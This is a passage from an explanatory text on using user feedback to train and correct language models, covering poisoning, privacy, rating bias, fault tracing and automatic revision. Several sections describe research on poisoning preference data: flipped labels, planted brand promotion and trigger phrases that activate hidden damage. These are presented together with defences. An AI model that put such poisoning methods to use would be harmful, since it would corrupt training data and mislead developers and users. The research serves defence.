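Later attacks made bad data harder to spot. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that promoted or disparaged a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. With poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data, the reward model favored the attacker's answers 80–95% of the time over the ones people had originally preferred. Automatic detection worked poorly because the planted answers closely resembled ordinary ones. Training the reward model and the policy on separate data reduced the effect. However, this attacker could write both responses in a pair, which someone with only rating buttons can't do.

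A defence from October 2026 doesn't try to identify the attacker at all. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much damage each preference pair could do if someone had reversed its label. The score for pair $i$ is

$$s_i = \beta \,\big\lVert \psi(x_i, y_c) - \psi(x_i, y_r) \big\rVert$$

Here $\psi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers describing them, and $\beta$ is the constant from the DPO loss. The score measures how much a reversed label would shift that pair's contribution to a training step. It depends only on how different the two responses are, so it's the same whichever one the user preferred, and the developer can compute it before training.

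If the developer expects at most $K$ reversed labels, the method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. With $N$ pairs in total, any remaining reversed labels can shift a training step by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $\delta$ is the highest remaining score. Another version keeps every pair but gives high-scoring pairs less weight.

By design, the method discards some good data. It removes the pairs whose responses differ most, which could easily include a comparison between a safe command and a disastrous one. In the experiments, outright removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring pairs. The mathematical guarantee covers only log-linear policies, which learn how much weight to give a fixed set of features and are far simpler than a full language model. Yang and colleagues have so far tried more complex policies only in small, preliminary experiments.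 The developer also has to guess $K$. Finally, the analysis assumes an attacker who reverses labels on existing pairs, whereas Hillel and colleagues' attacker also chooses the prompts.

### Separating taste from faults

The developer next sets aside requests that should change the answers for only one user, such as the one for vegan pasta. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one person prefers and another finds too wordy.

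Filtering out personal preferences can discard a report of a fault because the user phrased it as a wish. For example, a user who says "I'd rather see the rows first" is asking to check which rows a command will delete, which is good practice for anyone. Some preferences are also shared by a group, such as blind users who don't want tables because their screen readers handle them badly. The developer can save a preference for the user who expressed it, and consider applying it more widely if many others ask for the same thing.

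### Checking factual corrections

Raters often prefer a fluent wrong answer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking, expert labels and comparison with retrieved documents as remedies. User corrections need the same treatment. Market data would show that the fall in share prices is fake, and no reference work lists a wag. The developer can test a corrected database command on a copy of the table. The insecure code would pass a test like this because it works, so code also needs a security check.

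Some true corrections will fail verification because no source contains them yet. A user may know about a bug that appeared yesterday or a clinic's new opening hours. The developer should label such a correction "unconfirmed" and check it again later, since treating it as false would penalize the users with the newest information.

### Whether detail helps the developer or the attacker

A single comment or correction is easier to check than a single rating. If a user gives the fake financial news a thumbs-up, the developer can check only the answer itself. A comment or correction also contains a claim, reason or command that someone can check, and a false one may reveal that the sender is unreliable.

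Training on users' own words also gives an attacker more power. Hillel and colleagues measured this by putting false answers straight into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers, whereas the same number of dishonest ratings had no lasting effect on open answers about facts. A correction box lets every user put text straight into the training data unless someone checks the corrections first.

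Separate quality scores help an attacker target a single quality. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset that scored answers individually for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To damage truthfulness, for example, the researchers reversed the preference in pairs where one answer was more truthful but the two were about equally good overall, which made the change harder to notice. They also added a short, ordinary phrase to the poisoned prompts so that the damage would appear only when a prompt contained that phrase. Not collecting separate scores gives a developer little protection, because an attacker can use a language model to estimate them.

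Fu and colleagues also tested how easily 22 models would learn to mention a planted name, such as a brand or a politician, after training on data that was 3% poisoned. Mentions rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by about 82 points in another, and larger models weren't consistently safer. An attack that failed on one model may therefore still work on its successor.

### Removing private data

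Detailed feedback is more likely than a vote to contain private information. Someone reporting the deletion command may paste in real customer records, or a password, to show what happened. Software can search for email addresses, account numbers and access keys, but deleting them may also delete the cause of the fault. If a database query fails only because a surname contains an apostrophe, replacing "O'Brien" with "O'Connor" protects the customer and keeps the apostrophe. Removing private information is the last step before training, but the software should mask obvious private details before any reviewer reads the record.

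Protecting privacy can also make it harder to limit each user's influence. Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs and doesn't combine it with a person's other conversations. Once the IDs are gone, nobody can count how many ratings came from one account. The developer has to cap the ratings per account before removing the IDs, or replace each ID with a random code and delete the code after filtering.

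### What companies keep when a user gives feedback

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lets a rating override a user's opt-out from training, and Anthropic and Google have similar exceptions. These rules apply to personal accounts as of late 2026.

| Assistant | What the company collects with the feedback | Use after the user has opted out | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | May train models on it | No period stated for feedback |
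| Claude | The entire conversation | May train models on it | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini | The last 24 hours of chats, if the user has turned off "Keep Activity" | May use it to improve machine-learning technologies | Up to 3 years |

Claude's terms of service are worded more firmly than its help pages. According to a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Anthropic "will use" material for training when users give feedback on it, even if they have opted out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded a similar exception when Anthropic began training on chats unless people turned the setting off. If users decline training and give no feedback, Anthropic keeps their chats for 30 days, but one click to give feedback can extend that to five years for that conversation.

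According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback on a Gemini conversation also includes the user's other chats from the previous 24 hours, with uploaded files and data from connected apps. A complaint about a database command could therefore send Google a medical question the user asked that morning. Google does separate reviewed feedback from the user's account. Claude's rule excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the conversation.

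Business customers get stronger protection by default, but feedback is an exception for them too. Anthropic doesn't normally train on business customers' conversations, but it may when one of their employees presses a thumbs button or reports a bug. In OpenAI's Playground, a user who shares feedback also sends the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets, and Anthropic says it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". These descriptions are too general to show how well the filtering works. A developer who wants feedback from cautious users could let them choose each time whether to send only the rating, the faulty answer or the whole conversation. Some complaints would then lack the context needed for training, but the developer could still count them.

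## Finding the domains where a model is weak

After filtering the feedback, a developer can look for the kinds of use where the model fails most often. A model is robust across domains if the quality of its answers doesn't drop when the subject, language, user group or task length changes.

An average failure rate can hide a lack of robustness. Suppose a coding assistant fails on 5% of its tasks. If five tasks in six are short and it fails on 2% of those, it fails on 20% of the long ones. The average can also change while the model stays the same. If the model is worse at law than at coding and legal questions become a larger share of its use, the overall failure rate rises.

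### A table of domains and faults

The basic tool is a table with a row for each domain and a column for each type of fault. In this invented example, experts checked a random sample of responses from each domain, whether or not users had rated them. Each faulty response counts once, under its main fault.

| Domain | Responses checked | Wrong | Incomplete | Ignored the request | Failure rate (95% interval) |
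|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5% (3.3–7.6%) |
| Legal questions | 400 | 38 | 6 | 4 | 12% (9.2–15.6%) |
| Relationship advice | 400 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4% (2.5–6.4%) |
| Translation into Swahili | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% (5.5–26.1%) |

The developer can read along a row to see what kind of repair a domain needs. Most of the faulty legal answers are wrong, so better sources may help, while longer answers probably won't. Reading down a column shows whether a problem is general or limited to certain domains. If "incomplete" were high in every row, the cause might be a length limit that applies everywhere. The developer should also count severe faults separately, because this table gives a command that deletes every account the same weight as one that leaves out a comment.

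Someone also has to assign each conversation to a row. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to match conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to 332 work activities from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. People agreed with each other at about 0.51 and with the model at about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the user's side, each conversation matched about three activities on average, so the study split it equally among them to avoid counting it more than once. Because such labels are uncertain, a few broad rows are safer than hundreds of narrow ones.

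### Why ratings can make equal domains look different

Filling the table with user ratings is much cheaper than using expert checks, but people rate more readily in some domains than in others. Database questions and travel planning could therefore receive different numbers of negative ratings even if the model fails equally often on both, every failure leaves the user dissatisfied, and all the raters are honest.

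| | Database questions | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Thumbs down | 200 (4% of dissatisfied users) | 50 (1% of dissatisfied users) |
| Thumbs up | 475 (0.5% of satisfied users) | 950 (1% of satisfied users) |
| Negative share of ratings | 29.6% | 5% |

Going by the ratings, the model looks six times worse at database questions. A developer might spend months on them for no good reason.

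Other kinds of feedback have the same problem. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), people often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they like it. Complaints can also depend on the quality of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than random ones on the model-comparison site they studied, but found no such difference in WildChat.

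Inverse probability weighting corrects for unequal rating rates. If a dissatisfied user has a 4% chance of rating, each thumbs-down stands for 25 dissatisfied users, so it counts 25 times. In the same domain, each thumbs-up counts 200 times. With $p_i$ as the chance that user $i$ would leave a rating, the estimate for database questions is:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{thumbs down}} 1/p_i}{\sum_{\text{all ratings}} 1/p_i} = \frac{200/0.04}{200/0.04 + 475/0.005} = \frac{5{,}000}{100{,}000} = 5\%$$

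But the developer rarely knows $p_i$. They can see that 675 people left ratings, but not how many of the other 99,325 were dissatisfied. They would get the same ratings if the model failed 20% of the time and ratings came from 1% of dissatisfied users and about 0.6% of satisfied users.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the error that arises when users rate some topics and some outcomes more than others. They simulated such users on a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, treating those scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best statistical model missed by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough prior knowledge of how often people rate. Versions without that knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points.

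They argue that a developer can learn this from the feedback itself, by looking at how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. The database example is a reason to doubt this, because thumbs-down are less than half as common as thumbs-up there, even though dissatisfied users are eight times as likely to rate.

A simpler correction, weighting each domain by its share of traffic, doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, 14.9% of all ratings are negative. Giving the two domains equal weight raises that to 17.3%, further from the true rate of 5%. The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a domain are equally likely to rate, and in the example they aren't.

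It isn't clear how large the bias is in real products. Morandi and Viswanathan cite one deployed system whose ratings implied 34% quality when the corrected figure was 83%. Tomlinson and colleagues also distrusted ratings for comparing tasks, so they drew about 100,000 Copilot conversations at random and another 100,000 that users had rated, and had a model judge whether Copilot had completed each user's task. Across work activities, completion rates and the share of positive ratings had a correlation above 0.75, and image generation and data analysis scored low on both measures. So ratings may rank domains fairly well even when they give the wrong failure rate. But completion is hard to judge. In a later check on WildChat, two people's judgments of it had a correlation of only 0.25.

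### What a random audit adds

An audit, in which experts check randomly chosen responses, avoids the problem because the choice of responses doesn't depend on which ones users rate. It also provides estimates of the missing rating probabilities. If experts find faults in 20 of 400 database responses, about 5,000 of the 100,000 are faulty. Users gave 200 thumbs-down, so about 4% of the faulty responses received one.

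The audit provides the failure rate, but knowing the rating probabilities lets the developer estimate it from ratings between audits. If thumbs-down ratings rise to 320 the next month on the same traffic, the developer can estimate 8,000 failures, or 8%. This works only while people's rating habits stay the same, and a redesigned button could change them. The ratings also provide 200 examples of faults to study, compared with only 20 from the audit.

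The estimates are still rough. The 95% interval for 20 failures in 400 runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the share of failures that led to a thumbs-down could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The intervals here come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one when failures are few:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

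Here $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, $n$ is the number of responses checked, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of $n$, so halving its width takes about four times as many checks. In the first table, legal questions and Swahili translation have almost the same failure rate, but only legal questions are clearly worse than coding. The Swahili result could easily be bad luck, so the developer should check more translations before trying to fix anything. Small samples also make it hard for an A/B test to detect a change within one domain.

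Morandi and Viswanathan's model handles small domains by partial pooling, which pulls each domain's estimate toward the average of all domains, most strongly where there is little data. If the pull is equivalent to adding 100 responses with a 5% failure rate, a domain with 2 failures in 10 moves from 20% to 6.4%, while one with 200 in 1,000 moves only to 18.6%. Pooling prevents false alarms, but it can also make a weak small domain look ordinary, so a developer should report the number of responses beside the pooled estimate.

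### How dissatisfaction differs by domain

Ratings and audits cover only a small share of conversations. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, a method for estimating satisfaction in the rest. SPUR has a language model write its own list of signs to look for.

GPT-4 reads conversations that ended in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and gives up to three reasons for each user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses the reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For Bing Copilot, signs of satisfaction included thanking the assistant and asking follow-up questions, and signs of dissatisfaction included repeating a request and pointing out errors. GPT-4 then checks a new conversation for each sign and scores any it finds from 1 to 10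 for its likely effect on the user. The overall score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

The researchers tested SPUR on Copilot and three datasets from more specialized assistants. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much F1 rose when SPUR used signs learned from that dataset instead of from Copilot.

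| Dataset | GPT-4 without a list | SPUR | Gain from a list made for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 68.3 | 75.4 | – |
| MWOZ (bookings) | 53.6 | 59.0 | 20.8% |
| SGD (various services) | 71.9 | 72.6 | 9.5% |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | 57.0 | 66.3 | 9.2% |

The last column is the strongest evidence that what makes a conversation bad differs between domains. Wrong information caused much of the dissatisfaction with Copilot. Users of the booking assistant were more often unhappy because they had to do the searching themselves or settle for something they liked less. A developer who applied Copilot's list to every domain would miss many of those complaints.

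SPUR needed only about 400 rated conversations from Copilot, but a much simpler statistical method trained on the same data scored 73.3, almost as high as SPUR. SPUR's main advantage is that it also gives reasons. It is less reliable for finding where in a conversation the fault lies. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), it did relatively poorly at judging satisfaction message by message, possibly because Lin and colleagues designed it for whole conversations.

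SPUR also learns only from people who rate, so it may overlook how other users show dissatisfaction. The same domain could also look good or bad depending on whether the developer counts feedback from buttons or from messages. Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect thanks and complaints, then ran them on Copilot for a week. Users gave more positive feedback through the buttons and more negative feedback in their messages.

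### Turning comments into measures and prompts

A table of faults shows where to look, but users' comments often explain what they wanted instead. In *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, Yuan, Cho and Weston (2024) turned thousands of comments into rules for a whole system. They used BlenderBot 2, an older Meta chatbot in which one part wrote an internet search query and another wrote the answer from the results.

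A program first grouped comments with similar meanings. The researchers read the groups, merged overlapping ones and wrote a short list of criteria for a good result. They used the criteria to design measurements and to tell GPT-3.5 how to rewrite bad results. They then trained the chatbot on examples that users had liked and on rewritten results that passed an automatic quality check.

The first case study covered 5,135 comments about search queries. In 53% of them, users suggested a query of their own. Others wanted shorter queries, more common words or more specific keywords, and 8% said that the query was irrelevant. These comments led to four criteria: rephrase the question, be specific, use common words and be concise. An automatic classifier judged 29% of queries satisfactory after training, compared with 8.8% before. Training only on queries that users had liked raised the figure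 to just 12.9%.

The second case study covered 13,947 comments about answers. Of these, 27% restated what the user wanted, and another 31% told the chatbot to use its search results or pointed to the one that contained the answer. The criteria were to base answers on search results, keep them relevant and sound confident. The table shows the share of answers that passed each automatic check.

| Version of the chatbot | Satisfactory | Helpful | Supported by search results |
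|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.9% | 22.0% | 58.3% |
| Better search queries only | 40.9% | 29.8% | 58.4% |
| Also trained on answers users liked | 41.7% | 31.5% | 53.7% |
| Rewritten answers added to the training | 55.7% | 44.5% | 66.7% |
| Rewriting also used people's comments on each answer | 61.2% | 47.8% | 68.5% |
| Rewriting used GPT-3.5's comments instead | 54.7% | 45.6% | 66.7% |

People's comments on individual responses helped even after the general criteria were in place, but GPT-3.5's comments helped little or not at all. People often pointed to the search result that contained the answer, while GPT-3.5 tended to write only that the response was unhelpful.

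The satisfaction scores probably overstate the improvement, because a classifier trained on the same kind of ratings selected the training examples. The chatbot was also small and old by 2024 standards, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

Turning complaints into rules, such as the confidence criterion, can create new faults. In about 4% of the comments on answers, users complained that the chatbot kept saying "I'm not sure" or "I don't know", so the researchers counted any answer with those phrases as a failure. Users may well have been right about this chatbot, which had search results to rely on. But in a legal domain, the same measure would penalize a model for admitting real doubt.

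### Tracing complaints to a component

Better search queries improved BlenderBot 2's answers even without retraining the part of the system that wrote the answers. So an earlier step had caused some of the bad answers that users complained about. Modern assistants have many more steps, and a developer who retrains the wrong one may not solve the problem.

In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) tried to find the causes of complaints about NVInfo AI, a chatbot that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about company matters. A routing model sends each question to one of seven specialized parts, such as one for company policies. Other components rephrase the question, search for documents, rank them and write the answer. Over three months, users gave the chatbot 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down.

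| Component at fault | Thumbs-down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 26 (5.3%) | A question about vacation days in Canada went to the part that handles public holidays |
| Rephrasing | About 16 (3.2%) | "RESS", the real estate and site services team, became "Resource Planning" |
| Other | 453 (91.5%) | – |

Shukla and colleagues call routing and rephrasing the two major causes of failure, but together they account for less than 9% of the complaints. The paper lists other steps that could fail, including document search and answer writing, but doesn't count the complaints for each. The team estimated the 3.2% figure for rephrasing from the 250 complaints it had time to read, but the counts don't fully agree, since ten rephrasing errors in 250 would be 4%.

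Automatic tracing was unreliable. An LLM judge flagged 140 routing errors, but only 32 were real. By these counts, 77% of its flags were false alarms, though the paper reports 77% as the rate at which the judge detected errors.

The repairs mostly made the system faster. A fine-tuned routing model about a ninth the size of the old one had the same 96% accuracy and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. A smaller rephrasing model raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the team had generated both its training and test questions from just four real errors. The system now answers both example questions in the table correctly. The team did not measure whether complaints fell overall.

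The RESS error also shows why a rule from one system may not suit another. In the preprint *System-Level Natural Language Feedback* (2023), the instructions for rewriting BlenderBot 2's search queries include replacing abbreviations with their full names. That makes sense for searching the web, but the error at NVIDIA was a wrong expansion of a company abbreviation.

Tracing a complaint to the mistake that caused it is harder still for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a user asks an agent how many accounts are inactive. The agent assumes that anyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days is inactive, writes a query and reports 12,000 accounts. The user replies, "That's far too many." The user is objecting to the number in the final report, but the agent made the mistake before it wrote the query, when it assumed what "inactive" meant.

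Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, developed a method at Huawei that works backward from such a complaint. A language model labels earlier steps by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or only displayed it. It can also identify a necessary step the agent left out. The method then links the steps and weights each link by how strongly the error seems to have passed along it. A path's strength is the geometric mean of its weights, so two links with weights of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. Steps that introduced an error and have a strong path to the complaint rank highest. A model then proposes repairs to the top-ranked steps and judges which would resolve the complaint with the fewest changes.

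On two sets of failed agent runs, the method found the responsible step more often than the best alternative, by 37% and 14% in relative terms. These tests used a complaint generated from the record of each failure. On a third set, from telecommunications work with real user feedback, the method found 33% more of the true causes than the best alternative, but its F1 was only 10% higher, so it probably raised more false alarms. Jiang and colleagues don't rerun the agent with the proposed repair. This saves computation, but a developer should test the repair before concluding that the method found the cause.

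### What ratings cannot show

Tracing and weighting both start from feedback, so neither helps with faults that nobody notices. If a database query leaves out accounts created before 2015 but returns a believable total, the user may give it a thumbs-up. Inverse probability weighting would then estimate how many users were satisfied, not how many answers were correct.

Comparing an audit with user ratings can reveal the domains where ratings miss many failures. Suppose experts find that 12% of 100,000 legal answers are faulty, but users gave only 60 thumbs-down, or one for every 200 faulty answers, compared with one for every 25 in the database example. Either people with legal questions rarely use the buttons or they rarely notice the faults. The developer can find out which by asking a random sample of them whether the answer was right. Even asking directly may not reveal the problem in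 personal domains, where the harms from answers that users like are concentrated.

Ratings also can't show domains that people have abandoned. If half the people who ask legal questions give up on the assistant, complaints about legal answers may fall by half or more while the answers stay just as bad. If the people who got the worst answers leave, the remaining ratings may even improve.

Usage data from Copilot are consistent with this kind of sorting. Tomlinson and colleagues had a model estimate how much of each work activity Copilot could help with, and people used Copilot more for activities where the estimate was higher (a correlation of 0.64). They suggest that users have discovered what Copilot does well. The correlation can't show whether people tried Copilot for other activities and gave up, or never needed help with them.

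To find missing domains, a developer can look for kinds of work that are common in the world but rare in the product. Tomlinson and colleagues compared Copilot's use with a rough estimate of how often American workers perform each activity. Some gaps are expected, because a chatbot can't do physical work such as installing a boiler. For the other gaps, the developer can write test questions, have experts grade the answers, and ask people who stopped using the product what they had tried to do with it.

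## Using feedback to correct answers automatically

Training a model to do better in a weak domain can take weeks. In the meantime, a system can use each complaint to correct the answer it was about, often while the user is still in the conversation.

### The correction loop

Suppose the user who received `DELETE FROM users` replies, "this deletes everyone". An automatic correction then takes five steps.

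1. Detect the complaint. The system decides whether the message criticizes the last answer or asks for something new.
2. Locate the fault. Here it is the missing condition, but an agent may have made the mistake many steps before the user saw anything wrong.
3. Revise the answer. A model reads the conversation, the faulty answer and the complaint, and adds `WHERE status = 'inactive'`.
4. Check the revision. The system runs the new command on a copy of the table and confirms that it removes the inactive accounts and changes nothing else.
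5. Decide whether to store the lesson for later conversations.

A mistake in the first step can spoil a good answer, because the system will try to correct it when nothing was wrong. Such mistakes are common. Liu and colleagues labelled whole conversations by hand and found that only 61% of the messages their automatic detector had flagged as feedback were feedback.

The fourth step is easy for a database command but hard for most prose. In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an LLM judge to read the complaint, compare the old and new answers, look for new errors and decide whether the revision had addressed the complaint. Their human annotators did a similar check and reported that they couldn't rule out new errors, because the answers were long and covered many subjects. A system that revises legal or medical answers should therefore keep the old version and show the user what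 changed.

### Why good feedback may not produce a good revision

Even a correct and detailed complaint doesn't guarantee a correct revision. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on nine sets of questions with known answers, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It could see the correct answer, and for some sets a full solution, but wasn't allowed to reveal the answer. The tested model could retry up to ten times and could see all its earlier attempts and the explanations.

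The researchers compared each model's final score with the score it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Every model fell short, the best by 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts, so a correction system gains little from trying many more times.

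A classifier then sorted the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 had failed to solve. In 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the version and question set, the feedback was clear and accurate. Most of the other failures involved poor feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing an option after receiving feedback that it was wrong.

Detailed feedback still helped much more than just "The answer is wrong!" With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 percentage points more than without them. Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, though on multiple-choice questions this partly amounts to eliminating options.

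It remains unclear why models fail to correct some answers. Neither a model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which questions it would fail to correct. Different models failed on different questions, so a developer could try giving a failed correction to another model. The researchers call these failures "resistance", which may be too strong a word in some cases, because a model can understand a correction and still lack the skill to carry it out. No model got more than 20% right on a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, even after ten attempts. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use feedback better.

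In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA describe a simpler failure. They trained a model to edit answers according to written feedback, but it returned about 30% of them unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. This was probably because they had fine-tuned it on human edits, which leave most of an answer as it is, so the model could match most of the edited text by copying the original. They then trained a reward model to prefer good edits over copies and edits that ignored the feedback. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the copying stopped.

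### Separate models for feedback and editing

HelpSteer3 contains comments and edits from more than 7,000 paid annotators. Some wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful an answer was, and others edited the answer to follow those comments. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. Wang and colleagues kept these edits as examples of what the editing model should avoid.

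One system uses a model trained to write feedback and another trained to edit. When a third model drafts an answer, the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The system drops any comment that calls the answer perfect, and the editing model revises the draft using up to three of the rest. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, this raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model improved only from 85.0 to 87.0. The stronger model reached 92.7 when the system produced eight drafts, used about 16 useful comments on each and picked the best result. That required generating about 16 times as much text.

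The comments seem to matter only for hard prompts. The table compares the stronger model's own answers with edited versions, before the reinforcement learning stage.

| Version of the answer | Arena Hard (hard prompts) | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without feedback | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Edited with feedback | 86.4 | 64.4 |

The Arena Hard differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1.5 points either way. In a small human comparison of the full system, people preferred the edited answer on 16 of 44 prompts and the original on 7, and saw no real difference on 21.

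A developer could replace the feedback model's comments with a real user's complaint, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that. Users' complaints are usually shorter and vaguer than the feedback from their annotators, who could take time to check facts online and wrote 438 characters on average.

### The case against using users' words

Liu and colleagues tested whether a strong model needs the user's complaint to improve an answer, or does just as well answering the original request afresh. They took 1,000 exchanges with apparent complaints from each of two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in those conversations, wrote two new answers for each exchange, one after seeing only the user's request and the other after also seeing the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored both new answers.

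| What the reward model saw | LMSYS: feedback-based answer won | WildChat: feedback-based answer won |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the complaint | 48% | 44% |
| The request only | 19% | 9% |

So using the complaint didn't produce a better answer on average, even when the reward model was given the complaint. The second row is harder to interpret because if a user first asks to delete inactive accounts and then adds "only the ones older than a year", an answer that includes the limit will look wrong to anyone who sees only the first message.

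Both new answers usually beat the original when the reward model's input included the complaint. On LMSYS, the feedback-based answer won 89% of the time and the fresh answer 81%. On WildChat, the figures were 84% for the feedback-based answer and 89% for the fresh one. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a stronger model.

The researchers also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose prompts come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the results, and the scores below are averages over five training runs.

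| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: fresh answers | MT-Bench: feedback-based answers | WildBench: fresh answers | WildBench: feedback-based answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on feedback-based answers led to better MT-Bench scores in three of the four cases and worse WildBench scores in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training. Training on fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts gave slightly better WildBench scores in every case than training on prompts that had drawn complaints, so complaints did not identify especially useful prompts for that benchmark.

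Liu and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks favor different behavior. WildBench prompts state explicitly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely. The training method could well teach a model to guess this way, because each example pairs the user's first request with an answer shaped by what the user wrote later.

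### The case for using them

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' words do help, but that the usual way of comparing answers hides the benefit. They asked whether the revision had fixed the particular fault, rather than which answer was better overall. They applied this test to 2,000 answers with planted errors and to 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, using Gemini 3 Flash as the large model and Qwen3-8B as the small one.

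By this measure, feedback helped both models on both kinds of fault. On real conversations, it raised the large model's success rate by 19 percentage points and roughly doubled the small model's. For the small model on planted errors, the paper gives two sets of results, both showing a gain of more than 30 points. The main text reports a rise from 42.7% to 77.9%, while the breakdown by error type averages 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it.

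For both models, a message that only named the problem produced more than half the improvement that full instructions did. This is encouraging because many users can describe a fault they couldn't fix.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong may even do harm. When the planted error reversed a cause and its effect, this feedback lowered the large model's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. The drop could be chance, since there were only about 100 questions for each error type. But a model that isn't told which part is wrong may change a part that was right, so asking the user what they meant could be safer than revising immediately.

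### Why an LLM judge can miss a successful correction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions directly, as many developers do. On real conversations, it chose the large model's revision made without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one made with feedback 32.5% of the time. These choices may have been right, because both revisions may have fixed the fault and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways. So the researchers looked at just the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault.

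| Source of the fault | Model that wrote the revisions | Cases | Judge preferred the answer that fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Large | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations | Small | 274 | 54% |

The judge preferred an original answer to a copy with one planted error at least 96.6% of the time for every error type. That comparison was easier because the two texts were almost identical. Two independent revisions differ in many ways, and a polished style can outweigh a remaining error. According to another model's classification of the changes, feedback led to more corrections of content and fewer changes of style.

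Models also seem to be worse at judging corrections of errors that they can't fix without feedback. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model in which only the revision based on feedback had fixed the error. It chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A developer who lets a model approve its own corrections may therefore lose some of those where users' feedback mattered most.

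In these comparisons, the judge saw only the two answers and the conversation before the complaint. An obvious remedy is to show it the complaint too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reward model chose the feedback-based answer far more often when it was given the complaint. But a judge that sees a mistaken complaint may reward the answer that obeys it.

### How far the evidence goes

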